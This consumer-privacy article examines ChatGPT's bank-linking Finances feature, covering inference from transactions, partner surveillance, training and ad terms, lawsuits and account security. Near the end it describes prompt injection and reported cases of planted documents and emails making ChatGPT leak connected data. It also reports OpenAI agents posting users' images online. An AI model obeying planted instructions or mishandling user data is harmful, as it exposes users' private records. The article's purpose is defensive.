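| 26 October | Transfer to Dana R., with the note "sofa bed" | −$60 | The user bought furniture from Dana, or slept on it |

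The payments and withdrawals come to $994, a small part of most household budgets. Even so, many readers would guess that the user is separating from a partner and preparing to move out. That guess rests mainly on the law firm and the application fee appearing two weeks apart, but family lawyers also handle adoptions, and parents often pay application fees for their adult children.

Now suppose the user asks ChatGPT in one conversation how much to save for a deposit and the first month's rent on a one-bedroom apartment. In another, the user asks it not to mention the storage unit again because "he sometimes uses this laptop".

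The first remark shows that the application fee is part of a plan to rent a home for one or two people. The second shows that a man has access to the laptop and that the user is hiding something from him. The obvious conclusion is now that the user is secretly leaving a partner, has probably put aside $600 in cash, and may have somewhere to stay. The bank records don't show the secrecy, which is the most dangerous part for the wrong person to learn.

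The conclusion could also be wrong. Perhaps the user is helping their mother leave their father after 40 years of marriage. The user would then have paid for her legal consultation and storage unit, applied for an apartment for her, and bought her a sofa bed from Dana. The cash would pay a cleaner who comes on Mondays, the counselling would be for the user's insomnia, and the man who sometimes borrows the laptop would be the father. All nine entries and both remarks fit this story equally well.

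Bank records rarely show who a purchase was for, and the user's remarks don't make it clear here either. The remarks make a reader more confident without correcting the central mistake. Even a correct interpretation would compromise the privacy of a woman who may never have used ChatGPT, because it would reveal her plans.

ChatGPT might draw the wrong conclusion from a user's records and chats, and the mistake would matter more if it influenced later answers. OpenAI describes financial memories as details that users share, so ChatGPT should not save its own guesses among them, but the list is still worth checking occasionally.

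### What a chatbot adds to a budgeting app

Supporters of the feature can reply that budgeting apps already receive the same bank data. OpenAI says more than 9,000 apps and services use Plaid, and its help page uses a budgeting app as an example to explain how the connection works. A budgeting app linked to the invented user's checking account could receive all nine entries. Someone who has used one for years without trouble has good reason to be unconcerned by the warning that transactions are revealing, because they accepted that risk long ago.

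But a conventional budgeting app would probably not receive either remark. Its users might rename a category or set a savings target, but few would have any reason to explain their marriage. A chat window accepts whatever the user writes, and people asking about money tend to give their reasons. Someone asking whether they can afford to quit a job may well explain what is wrong with the job, the boss or their own health. Caswell's nightly journalling, which she described in Tom's Guide, shows how much a user can disclose. She says friends and neighbours also use AI as a therapist, diary or parenting assistant, though a few acquaintances are too small a sample to show how common this is.

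Financial memories can preserve some of these explanations. OpenAI also encourages users to tell ChatGPT about property, private loans and other things that no linked account covers. ChatGPT can therefore hold a fuller record of a user's finances than any bank does. An informal loan between relatives, for example, may not be recorded anywhere until a user types it in.

ChatGPT also makes the records much easier to search. Someone looking through a budgeting app for signs of a separation would have to scroll past weeks of groceries and spot the relevant entries. In ChatGPT, they could ask what was unusual about October. This convenience is the reason to use Finances, but it is just as useful to anyone else who gets into the account.

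None of these differences is unique to OpenAI. Perplexity's bank connection raises the same concern, and so would a budgeting app that added a chatbot with a long memory. Email providers have long held shopping receipts alongside private messages. The pooling objection therefore gives more reason to compare products by what they collect and remember than to conclude that OpenAI has done something unprecedented.

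Users can get much of the benefit while revealing less. They can correct a misleading total by telling ChatGPT to leave out a one-off $600 expense, without explaining the reason for it. Temporary chats suit personal conversations that need no bank data, because they do not create memories. For someone who already confides in ChatGPT every night, the simplest protection is to use a different company's app for budgeting, so that neither company holds both the chats and the bank records.

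### Joint holders, children and payees

A user can weigh these risks before linking an account, but other people who appear in the records do not get that choice. For a joint account, the linking steps that OpenAI describes do not include asking the other holder. ChatGPT then receives that person's purchases along with the user's.

Transaction records usually show which account a payment came from but not which account holder made it. If a wife links a joint account, ChatGPT could easily attribute her husband's counselling sessions to her, or tell her that "her" spending on restaurants has doubled. She would know which purchases were not hers, and the answer might prompt her to ask about them. Linking the account gives her no new access, since the same entries appear on the joint statement, but it gives OpenAI a record of her husband's spending and makes his purchases easier for her to analyse.

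The husband has little control over this, because the settings for disconnecting the account and deleting memories are in his wife's ChatGPT account. He may not even know about the link, since Plaid Portal shows people only the connections they made themselves. It would be courteous to ask the other owner before linking a joint account, or to leave the account out, although Plaid may still collect its records even then.

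Linking a child's account without the child's consent is less troubling than linking a spouse's account without consent, because an adult manages a custodial account and makes most of the child's financial decisions anyway. A savings account with a few birthday deposits also reveals little. A teenager's debit card reveals more, because its transactions can show where the teenager goes and when. Parents can usually get help with the household budget without linking that card.

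Payees have even less say. A babysitter, landlord or friend may appear by name in a transfer, possibly with a note. One payment normally reveals very little about the person who received it, and the payer's bank already has the record. The user's explanations are likely to be more intrusive. "I lent my brother $2,000" is useful for a budget, but adding that he lost his job because of his drinking gives OpenAI information about his health that he never agreed to share. OpenAI's examples of financial memories show that it expects users to mention other people. Users can mention them without giving their names or explaining their troubles.

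### When a partner controls the login

In some couples, the person most likely to misuse the records is the other partner. Bellini had studied this problem for years before commenting on Finances. Between February 2022 and January 2023, Bellini, Lee and colleagues audited 13 banking apps and 17 apps for sending money, including those of Chase, PayPal and Venmo, for *The Digital-Safety Risks of Financial Technologies for Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2023). They worked through each app as someone close to the victim might, rather than as the technically skilled attacker that security tests often assume. This person could pick up the phone, knew or could demand the password, and used only the app's ordinary screens.

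They first added another person's fingerprint to the phone, which an abusive partner could do while its owner was asleep. None of the 17 payment apps warned the user or signed them out. All the banking apps tested signed the user out and stopped accepting fingerprints, although four did not make the reason clear. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, was standard in 12 of the 13 banking apps, while eight of the payment apps relied on a username and password alone. The payment apps did not ask for a fingerprint when a signed-in user returned, so a partner holding the phone could keep watching the account.

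The researchers reviewed the policies of 16 payment apps and found that 11 held account owners responsible when someone else used their login, and only five had a rule against harassment.

To check whether these attacks resembled real cases, the team interviewed 12 people who worked in financial services or helped vulnerable customers. One described a man who saw a notification that his partner had received birthday money through a payment app. His fingerprint was already on her phone, so he could get in. Another interviewee had heard of survivors keeping money from relatives in a payment app as an escape fund. Linking such an account to ChatGPT would show the hidden money on the dashboard.

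One invented scenario that the researchers showed to interviewees closely resembles Finances. A student called Daphne links all her bank accounts to a single dashboard in her banking app. Her boyfriend, Jonas, secretly adds his thumbprint to her phone, opens the app while she sleeps and sends its alerts to his number. He then tells her which categories of spending are too high. He never takes any money, and read-only access would have been enough for everything he wanted to see.

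The audit did not include ChatGPT, and the apps may have changed since. It also looked for weaknesses and could not show how often abusers exploit them. *Shortchanged* (Bhattacharya, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which Bellini co-wrote, looked for real cases of financial abuse by a partner among 2.7 million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that handles consumers' disputes with financial companies. About 974,000 of the complaints included a searchable written account. The researchers used software to find mentions of a partner near words associated with financial abuse and to group similar complaints, then read the most likely cases. They found 513 accounts of such abuse.

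That number proves that the problem is real, but it isn't a reliable measure of how common it is, because the researchers designed the search to find examples and many victims never complain to a federal agency. The researchers downloaded the complaints in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so none of the cases can involve Finances.

The most straightforward lesson for ChatGPT users is to link a bank account only to a ChatGPT account that nobody else uses. Couples, families and flatmates may share a login to save money. If one of them links a bank account, everyone with the login can open the dashboard, ask ChatGPT about the transactions and read the financial memories. Even in a happy household, that could reveal a salary or spoil a surprise.

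A separate login may not keep out a partner who can use the same phone or laptop. Linking an account creates a second way to see the bank records, which the bank's own safeguards do not protect. A banking app may sign everyone out when someone adds a new fingerprint to the phone, but that does not block access to OpenAI's copy of the records. ChatGPT's optional two-factor login is worth turning on, but it is a weak defence against someone who can pick up the phone that receives the code.

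An abuser could also force a partner to link every account and hand over the login, or link a joint account to their own ChatGPT and monitor it there. In the second case, the victim has no ChatGPT setting to change. The data keeps syncing, so the abuser does not have to demand bank statements or search the house for receipts.

The October example looks more serious if the man who borrows the laptop is a violent partner. He could ask ChatGPT what was new that month and learn about the law firm, the storage unit and the apartment application in a single answer. The request to keep quiet about the storage unit would not protect the user, because he could read that request in the chat history.

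Read-only access prevents some of the abuse that Bellini and colleagues found possible in financial apps. A partner cannot use Finances to take money, freeze a card at the checkout or send insults in a payment note. Connecting Experian might help a victim discover a loan that a partner had taken out in their name, though the victim could also get a credit report without ChatGPT.

Anyone who suspects a partner is monitoring them has good reason not to link an account. If they have already linked one, disconnecting it may be risky, because a partner who checks the dashboard would notice the missing data. A lawyer interviewed for the audit raised a similar concern that banks could endanger survivors by contacting them. A domestic violence advocate can help plan which access to cut off first, and it is safest to contact one from a device the partner cannot reach.

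## Checking whether the data feeds training or advertising

OpenAI has the bank records in users' ChatGPT accounts, and it has business reasons to use them for more than answering questions. It trains its models on users' conversations, and in February 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT. Its terms for Finances include a rule on training but none on advertising.

### Whether OpenAI trains on financial conversations

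Conversations with Finances follow ChatGPT's training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which is under Data controls in settings. OpenAI included this rule in its launch announcement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts* claimed in its headline that the company "Keeps Mum on Data Use", which was therefore wrong about training, though fairer about advertising.

The launch coverage could easily have left readers unsure whether they had to opt in or opt out. ARY News' *ChatGPT personal finance feature tracks your spending and bank accounts* said they could "choose whether your data helps train OpenAI's models", which sounds as if ChatGPT would ask them when they linked an account. Quartz explained more clearly that existing opt-outs carry over, so someone who had already turned training off did not need to do it again for Finances.

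OpenAI doesn't say in either of its main documents on Finances whether training is on by default. On personal accounts, free or paid, it has long left training on until the user turns it off. Anyone on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plan who has never changed the setting should therefore assume that OpenAI may train on their financial conversations. Business accounts normally start with training off, but Finances is not available on those plans. Defaults can change, so checking the setting is safer than relying on an article about it.

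Training on a conversation adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better. It does not put the conversation in a database that other users can search, and a detail that appears only once is usually impossible to recover. But models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them, and deleting a chat later may not undo its effect on a model, so users who object to training are better off turning it off before their first question about money.

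### The gap between conversations and synced data

OpenAI's help page includes the question "Is my financial data used for model training?", but the answer covers only conversations. This leaves some doubt about whether synced account data is used for training.

The rule clearly covers what the user types and what ChatGPT writes back. If a user with the training setting on received a reply like the one in OpenAI's savings example, OpenAI could train on the salary and spending totals in that reply, even if it never trained on the bank records themselves.

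It is less clear whether a "conversation" includes the records ChatGPT reads while preparing an answer. If so, turning off the training setting also keeps those records out of training. Otherwise, OpenAI's terms for Finances neither permit training on them nor rule it out. The same uncertainty applies to the rest of the synced data.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trains on the financial records of users who have opted their conversations out of training. It would be perverse to exclude a conversation about a user's rent but train on the rent payments. However, OpenAI has not promised in writing to exclude the records, although it could do so in one sentence.

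Turning off ChatGPT's training setting limits what OpenAI can do with a user's conversations, but it has no effect on Plaid. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Plaid's policy as of July 2026 allowed it to use transaction data to develop and train AI systems. ConductAtlas found no specific way to opt out of this use, apart from deleting the data or withdrawing consent.

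### How ChatGPT Health and Claude compare

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for medical questions and records, in January 2026, it said it would not use conversations there to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its products. Users did not have to turn anything off. Four months later, OpenAI chose a weaker default for bank data. Weatherbed linked the two launches in The Verge with the joke about health records, but the difference in defaults is more damaging to OpenAI than the joke.

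Bank records also contain medical information, which weakens the case for protecting them less than medical records. A user who asks ChatGPT Health about therapy gets the stricter rule, while one who asks Finances why counselling costs have risen gets the ordinary training setting, even though both conversations suggest that the user is seeing a therapist.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, adopted a stricter rule for its own bank connection. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced the feature on 5 November. The feature also uses Plaid and has read-only access. Anthropic does not train its models on conversations in the Personal Finance hub, the feature's own area of the app. Users' usual privacy settings apply to anything they share with Claude elsewhere.

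In *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*, Chen (2026) pointed out to Engadget's readers that the two products have different privacy settings. The table compares the terms the companies had published by November.

| | Finances in ChatGPT | Personal Finance in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Training on finance conversations | Depends on the user's training setting | None on conversations in the hub |
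| Training on the synced records themselves | Not addressed in the terms for Finances | Not addressed in the launch article |
| Financial details shared in other chats | Same training setting | User's general privacy settings |
| Ads | On the Free and Go plans | None |
| Sponsored recommendations | Not addressed in the terms for Finances | None |
| Records available | Balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, with credit reports optional | Balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions |
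| US plans | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max and Ultra |

Anthropic's rule is better for people who never change their settings, but the difference is much smaller for ChatGPT users who have turned training off. Anthropic's promise also depends on where the user types. In *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, Ehsan (2026) called this a gap and advised readers to review their settings before pasting a bank statement into an ordinary chat. Claude's feature also collects less data than ChatGPT's. Ehsan notes that it cannot see investment holdings, interest rates or loan terms, so it is less useful for retirement planning but has less to expose.

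Anthropic offers its feature only to paying subscribers, so a fair comparison is with ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans, which also don't show ads. The points to compare are training, the records each company collects, and Anthropic's promise not to include sponsored recommendations.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to advertise its restraint. It launched Claude Personal Finance almost six months after OpenAI's launch and three days after filing an amended prospectus for a stock market listing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) noted that the company emphasized having no ads and not training on financial conversations. The motive doesn't make the terms less useful to customers, but like OpenAI's, they are the company's own promises.

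### Ads in the same product as bank records

Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out to The Record that OpenAI's announcement did not address whether financial data could eventually support advertising or other commercial targeting, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". For much the same reason, The Next Web objected to combining ads and bank data. Paolo Bietolini, an analytics engineer quoted in PPC Land's *ChatGPT can read your bank statements now*, warned that if the data became part of targeted advertising, "the level of profiling achieved would be hard to ignore".

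Advertising was only a future concern in May, because Pro subscribers saw no ads, but it became a current one in October, when Finances reached the Free and Go plans. In November, OpenAI's terms for Finances still didn't mention advertising. OpenAI also had a financial incentive to use the data for ads, since its internal target for 2026 advertising revenue was $2.4 billion, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026).

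On its general help page about ads, OpenAI states that it does not share conversations with advertisers and never sells them users' data. Advertisers cannot see chat history, memories or personal details, and they receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI also says it does not use conversations to build audience segments, which are groups that advertisers can pay to reach, such as people with credit card debt.

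These rules limit what advertisers receive much more than what OpenAI may use to choose an ad. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI guide for advertisers, explains that the company's system considers the context and intent of the current conversation, along with the advertiser's text and website. If ads personalisation is on, the system can also use "select signals" from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats, memory, and which ads the user has hidden or engaged with among the things that shape ads.

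Suppose someone on the Free plan links two credit cards and asks how to pay off the $6,400 they owe. ChatGPT reads the balances and writes a repayment plan. The ad system then looks for an ad that suits the conversation. If a company has submitted an ad for debt consolidation loans and OpenAI allows ads on that topic, the ad could appear below the plan.

OpenAI would have sold the lender a place to advertise at a moment when the user was worried about debt, without sharing the user's name, balance or chat. If the user clicked, the lender could infer from the ad that they were interested in consolidating debts, and would receive anything they typed into its application form. So OpenAI could keep its promise never to sell data while earning money from a conversation about the user's bank records.

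OpenAI might not allow this ad. During its test, it has kept ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". That could include lending and investment advice, which are heavily regulated in the United States, but finance is not among the examples. OpenAI should say whether the restriction covers finance, now that people can link bank accounts on the plans with ads.

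Bank data might influence ads in two other ways. One is through financial memories, since ChatGPT's memory can shape personalised ads. OpenAI describes financial memories as "used specifically to inform financial conversations", which suggests that it keeps them out of advertising, but it doesn't say so. The other is through synced account data. In what it has published about Finances, OpenAI neither says that the ad system uses this data nor excludes it from the "select signals".

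Free and Go users can reduce their exposure. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, declining personalisation limits ad selection to the current topic and a few signals such as general location and device type. That should keep out old chats and memories, but ads could still be based on the $6,400 debt while it is the current topic. Free users can also turn ads off in return for fewer daily messages, though OpenAI doesn't mention this option for Go. Upgrading to Plus or Pro also removes ads.

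### What OpenAI exchanges with marketing companies

OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites, which involves sharing some user data. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's US privacy policy of 30 April 2026 was the first to state explicitly that the company shares user information with outside marketing partners to target ads. Under the same policy, OpenAI can receive data from advertisers about people's purchases.

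WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* explains how OpenAI sends data to advertising platforms. If OpenAI shows someone an Instagram ad for Codex, its coding tool, it may want to know whether that person later signed up. To check, it can send the platform an identifier, such as an email address or a cookie ID, which is a code that lets a company recognise the same browser again.

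The platform could learn from this that a particular person uses an OpenAI product. None of the reports on the policy lists bank balances or transactions among the shared data. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* called the change a departure from OpenAI's promise never to sell user data to advertisers, but acknowledged that the new policy does not authorise sales. The policy does give data more ways to move between OpenAI and its advertising partners, which is a reasonable concern even if it isn't a sale.

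The coverage didn't address whether OpenAI might use purchase data from linked bank accounts to measure ads. Advertisers want to know whether someone who saw an ad later bought something, and a linked account often shows this. If a Free user saw an ad for a shoe shop and paid that shop a week later, OpenAI could match the two without asking the shop. Nothing suggests that OpenAI does this, but its terms for Finances don't rule it out.

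WIRED found the marketing setting on by default in the two free accounts it tested, and off in one Plus account and one Enterprise account. Four accounts are too few to establish the default for everyone, but users can check their own under Settings > Data Controls > Marketing Privacy. Turning off training does not turn off marketing or ads personalisation, which each have their own setting.

### Intuit and paid recommendations

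OpenAI's plans with Intuit could create a more direct link between bank data and revenue. At launch, OpenAI described credit card applications that would include an estimate of the user's approval odds. In another example, someone asks about the tax on a stock sale, gets an estimate and books a session with a local tax expert. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* said these features would come eventually, and none was part of the launch.

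They were still missing from OpenAI's terms for Finances in November. The help page covers connections through Plaid and Experian but not Intuit, although OpenAI said in May that Intuit support was "coming soon". It also lists opening accounts and filing taxes among the things ChatGPT cannot do. OpenAI has made some progress towards the plan, though, because the Experian connection it added in September supplies the kind of credit data needed to estimate approval odds.

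A company can profit from a recommendation without selling anyone's data. Card issuers and lenders often pay a website or app a referral fee when they approve a customer it sent them. Many budgeting apps earn money this way, as Ehsan points out, and so does Credit Karma, the credit score service that Intuit owns. The app can use the customer's records to choose which card to show, and the issuer does not need to receive any of those records until the customer applies.

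The best card for the customer may not be the one that pays the recommender the highest fee. A user who carries a steady $3,000 balance might be choosing between two cards. The first charges 17% interest, and its issuer pays no referral fee. The second charges 24% and offers travel points, and its issuer pays $200 for each approved customer. Over a year, the user would pay about $510 in interest on the first card and $720 on the second, before compounding. The recommender would earn $200 by steering the user towards the second card, which would cost the user $210 more in interest.

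OpenAI has not said in its Finances documents whether Intuit or a lender would pay it for recommendations. It promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but a card recommendation could be part of the answer, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would treat a referral fee as advertising. Anthropic has avoided the question for now by excluding sponsored recommendations and not offering credit cards or loans of its own.

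Many users will have little experience of this business model. According to Plaid figures reported by Ehsan, nearly two-thirds of US users who linked an account to an AI assistant had never used a personal finance app connected through Plaid. If ChatGPT adds card applications, those users should check whether OpenAI earns a fee, whether the choices include cards that pay it nothing, and exactly what the application sends to the lender.

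### The lawsuits over Google and Meta

The lawsuit that people on X mentioned when Finances launched is about tracking code on ChatGPT's website. Amargo Couture, a San Diego resident, sued OpenAI in federal court in the Southern District of California on 13 May 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims* reports that Couture had used ChatGPT to research health, financial and other personal matters.

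Couture alleges that OpenAI put Meta's Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics on ChatGPT.com. Website owners commonly use these tools to measure visits and advertising. When someone opens a page, their browser runs the tools' code and sends information about the visit to Meta or Google. According to the complaint, that information included users' conversation topics, email addresses and identifiers that could be used to recognise them over time, and OpenAI sent it without their knowledge or consent.

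The 36-page complaint makes four claims, including one under the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Couture wants to represent everyone in the United States who has entered a query on the site. A court would have to approve that group before the case could proceed as a class action.

Saje Lim had made similar allegations in federal court in northern California eight days earlier. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) described Lim's case as one of the first of its kind in federal court over information people had submitted to chatbots. *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, by the newsletter writer p4sc4l, reports that Lim dropped the case on 13 May, the day Couture sued. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so Lim could sue again, and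 it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

OpenAI had not publicly responded to the Couture allegations by 15 May, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Class action lawsuit allegedly accuses OpenAI of sharing ChatGPT user data* (2026). The case may have progressed since then, and the court docket, number 3:26-cv-03000, should show any answer from OpenAI and any rulings.

The most important factual dispute is likely to be over what data the tools sent. p4sc4l argues that the plaintiffs would need to prove that Meta and Google received the content of prompts, or something meaningful derived from it, and not just routine data about visits. OpenAI's April privacy policy does not settle this. Telling an advertising platform that someone asked about bankruptcy reveals much more than giving it their email address.

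Couture sued two days before anyone could link a bank account through Finances, so the original complaint cannot be about synced account data. Its allegations could still matter to Finances users because they cover financial questions typed into ChatGPT. If tracking code sent out conversation topics and remained on the site after May, it might have revealed that a Finances user was asking about debt. It would not automatically have received the user's transactions, which travel from Plaid to OpenAI's servers without passing through the code on the page. Users can install a browser extension that blocks both tools.

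## Securing the linked ChatGPT account

Anyone who can sign in to a user's ChatGPT account can ask about the bank records that Plaid sends directly to OpenAI's servers. In an account takeover, an intruder might get in with a stolen password, a fake sign-in page or malicious software on the user's computer. The records could also leak through a breach at OpenAI or one of its suppliers, or through prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that ChatGPT reads so that it follows their instructions instead of the user's. Several of the most common precautions, including a second login step, help only against account takeover.

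### What an intruder gains

Someone who took over a ChatGPT account would get what Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, described to The Record as "a consolidated picture" of the user's balances, spending, investments, debts and goals. They could not use Finances to send money, pay a bill or sell shares. Kelley considered view-only access much safer than an agent that can move money, but still not low-risk. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, warned that holding so much financial data on one platform makes the platform a valuable target.

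Both experts work for security companies that benefit when people worry about such threats. Noma sells protection for AI systems, and Acalvio sells decoys that lure hackers. Kelley's description is easy to check, though, against the Finances dashboard, which it closely matches. Varadarajan's warning does not distinguish between the takeover of one login, which exposes one household, and a breach of OpenAI's systems, which could expose a great many. Users can do a lot to prevent a takeover but very little to prevent a breach.

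Dylan Lerner of Javelin was less concerned, telling American Banker that banks might face no new security risks if ChatGPT connects to them in the same way as other apps that use Plaid. That is reasonable, since balances and transactions are much less useful for emptying an account than passwords and account numbers. But Lerner was talking about the risk to banks rather than to their customers, and a bank loses nothing when an intruder reads someone's transactions in ChatGPT unless the intruder uses them to commit fraud.

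An intruder could also change things inside ChatGPT, including credit alerts, which OpenAI lets users turn off. A thief who planned to borrow in the victim's name could disable them, and the victim might miss the warning about a new loan. After a suspected takeover, it is worth checking that the alerts are still on and that the financial memories contain nothing unfamiliar.

### How the records could make a scam convincing

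Suppose an intruder gets into Ellen's ChatGPT account. He sees that she has $11,200 in savings and paid a tyre shop $212.60 yesterday. Her financial memories show that she is saving for a deposit on her first home. He phones her and claims to work in her bank's fraud department.

The scam caller names Ellen's bank, which an ordinary scammer would have to guess, then quotes her tyre shop payment to the cent and asks whether she made it. When she says yes, he asks about a $1,900 payment to an electronics shop, which he has made up. She is more likely to believe him because he has just described a real payment. He tells her that a thief can reach her savings and that she must move them to a "safe" account, which belongs to him. He knows her balance, so he asks for an amount she can send. He also knows what the money is for and can pressure her by asking whether she wants to lose the house.

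Read-only access does not prevent this, because Ellen makes the transfer herself in her bank's app. Her bank may also be less willing to refund a payment she approved than one a thief made.

An intruder could use other records for other scams. Someone with $18,000 of card debt might receive a debt relief offer that quotes the right balance. Someone with a $312 car payment due on Friday might get a text on Wednesday with new payment details. The intruder could also call the bank and pose as the customer, because some banks ask callers to confirm a recent transaction.

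Neither Kelley nor Varadarajan described a case of a scammer using data from Finances. Scammers also manage without it, by buying leaked data or phoning thousands of people until someone believes them. Either way, knowing about a customer's purchases doesn't prove that a caller works for the bank, so Ellen should hang up and ring the number on the back of her card. A genuine bank will not ask her to protect her savings by moving them to an account she doesn't recognise.

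### Leaks at OpenAI and its suppliers

A strong password does not protect data that leaks from OpenAI itself. On 20 March 2023, a bug in open-source software used by ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and then found that the bug might also have revealed the payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email and billing addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

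In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyse visits to its website for software developers. The stolen data included developers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details. According to OpenAI, it did not include chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned those affected about scam emails, a likely use of the stolen data.

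Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the leak OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 was caused by the company's own AI agents, not an outside attacker. The agents had taken images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites. OpenAI identified 53 such images. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the disclosure, but some were still online. Mills called it the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

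The agents could reach the images because OpenAI was using them in training. Every image came from someone who had not opted out, so turning off the training setting would have protected these users. This is a stronger reason to turn it off than the vague worry that a model might memorise something.

OpenAI says it removes names, contact details and metadata before it trains on users' data. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) cites three people familiar with the company's practices who said some identifying information might remain. OpenAI would not tell Seetharaman and colleagues whether the images agents had posted showed real people, or when the agents had posted them. Removing names would protect a financial conversation even less, because de Montjoye and colleagues found that the remaining shops and dates can single someone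 out.

The first two incidents could not have involved Finances, which did not exist yet. In the third, OpenAI disclosed a leak of images, and neither news report mentions synced account data. OpenAI has not described what the images showed, and they might have included a screenshot of a bank statement that a user had uploaded. OpenAI's review of its agents' behaviour was due to take months, so more disclosures may follow the one in September.

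All three leaks were small compared with what Finances holds. The Plus subscribers each had details of one card exposed, while Finances holds years of purchases. Finances also depends on two suppliers, Plaid and Experian, that hold far more sensitive records than Mixpanel did.

### Instructions planted by strangers

An attacker can use prompt injection without stealing a password, because the user is already signed in. A language model receives the user's request and the material it is reading as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in that material for an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison has warned against combining access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out.

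Finances gives ChatGPT access to private data. Web pages, uploaded files and messages in other connected apps can expose it to text written by strangers, and it can send data out by browsing or emailing. Strangers can write very little in bank records, so these are a less useful place to plant instructions than an inbox. One exception is the note on an incoming transfer, if OpenAI receives those notes.

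Months before Finances launched, researchers demonstrated this danger with other kinds of private data. In August 2025, the security company Zenity showed that a planted document could make ChatGPT give away secrets from a connected Google Drive. A month later, another security company, Radware, reported that a planted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak personal information from a connected Gmail account.

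OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that these researchers reported. In December 2025, it said it had built an automated attacker to test its browser agent and had trained the agent to resist the attacks that worked. But it acknowledged that prompt injection, like fraud against people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Users should therefore expect the safeguards to stop most attempts, but not all.

OpenAI advises people using ChatGPT agent, which works in a virtual browser, to enable only the apps a task needs, and warns against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." The same caution makes sense with Finances. Users can have ChatGPT read unfamiliar files or websites in a temporary chat, which cannot access the linked accounts, and ask about money in a separate conversation.

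ChatGPT's app permissions may also help. OpenAI says they determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account and when it can act for the user, but the available settings vary by app and account. Finances users can check their settings to see which ones they have.

### Which settings help, and against what

At launch, OpenAI recommended one extra protection for the ChatGPT account, multi-factor authentication (often called two-factor login). Kelley also advised users to log out of other sessions, review their memory settings, turn off training for sensitive chats, and delete chats and memories they no longer need. She did not suggest linking fewer accounts, although this limits the harm from all three threats.

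| Step | Account takeover | Breach at OpenAI or a supplier | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Stops most people who have only the password | No effect | No effect |
| Logging out of all devices | Removes an intruder who is already signed in | No effect | No effect |
| Linking fewer accounts | Leaves less to read | Leaves less to leak | Leaves less to extract |
| Deleting financial memories | Hides goals and private debts | Leaves less to leak once OpenAI has erased them | Leaves less to extract |
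| Turning training off | No effect | Keeps future chats out of training data, the source of the 2026 image leak | No effect |

Users can turn on multi-factor authentication under Settings > Security and login. OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* lists an authenticator app, a prompt on a trusted device, a code sent by text or WhatsApp, and a passkey, which is a digital key stored on a phone, computer or hardware security key. A passkey is the best choice because it works only on the genuine site, whereas a fake sign-in page can ask for a six-digit code and pass it to a thief within seconds.

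Weaker sign-in methods remain available after a user adds a passkey. OpenAI offers the most secure method first, but anyone signing in can choose another that the user has enabled. If a user has both a passkey and text messages turned on, a thief who has taken over their phone number can request a code by text instead. An authenticator app is a safer backup for the passkey than text messages.

The backup matters because a user who loses every method is locked out. OpenAI then has to verify the user's identity, which can take a few days, before it emails an emergency login. It provides this login only once. In the meantime, the user could still cut off the bank connection through Plaid Portal. People who sign in to ChatGPT through Google or another company should protect that account as well, since it gives access to the ChatGPT account.

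Turning on multi-factor authentication does not sign anyone out, so an intruder who is already signed in can keep reading after the owner adds a passkey. Anyone who suspects a takeover should first change the password, if they use one, then turn on the second step, and finally choose "Log out of all devices". If they log out before changing the password, the intruder could sign back in with the old one.

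Logging everyone out can take up to 30 minutes, and an intruder can keep questioning ChatGPT during that time. It also won't help for long if malicious software on the user's computer can steal the next session, so that software needs to be removed first. Logging out won't stop a partner who has access to the user's unlocked phone.

Linking fewer accounts exposes less information. Ellen's caller relied on her savings balance, her recent purchases and her plans for a home. If she had linked only the card she uses for everyday shopping, he would still have known about her tyre purchase but not her $11,200 in savings. ChatGPT could still have told her what she spends on restaurants, though not how soon she could afford the deposit. For many people, losing that estimate is worth the added privacy. Regular transfers can still suggest that the user has an unlinked account, so linking a checking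 account that sends $400 to savings each month reveals more than linking a card.

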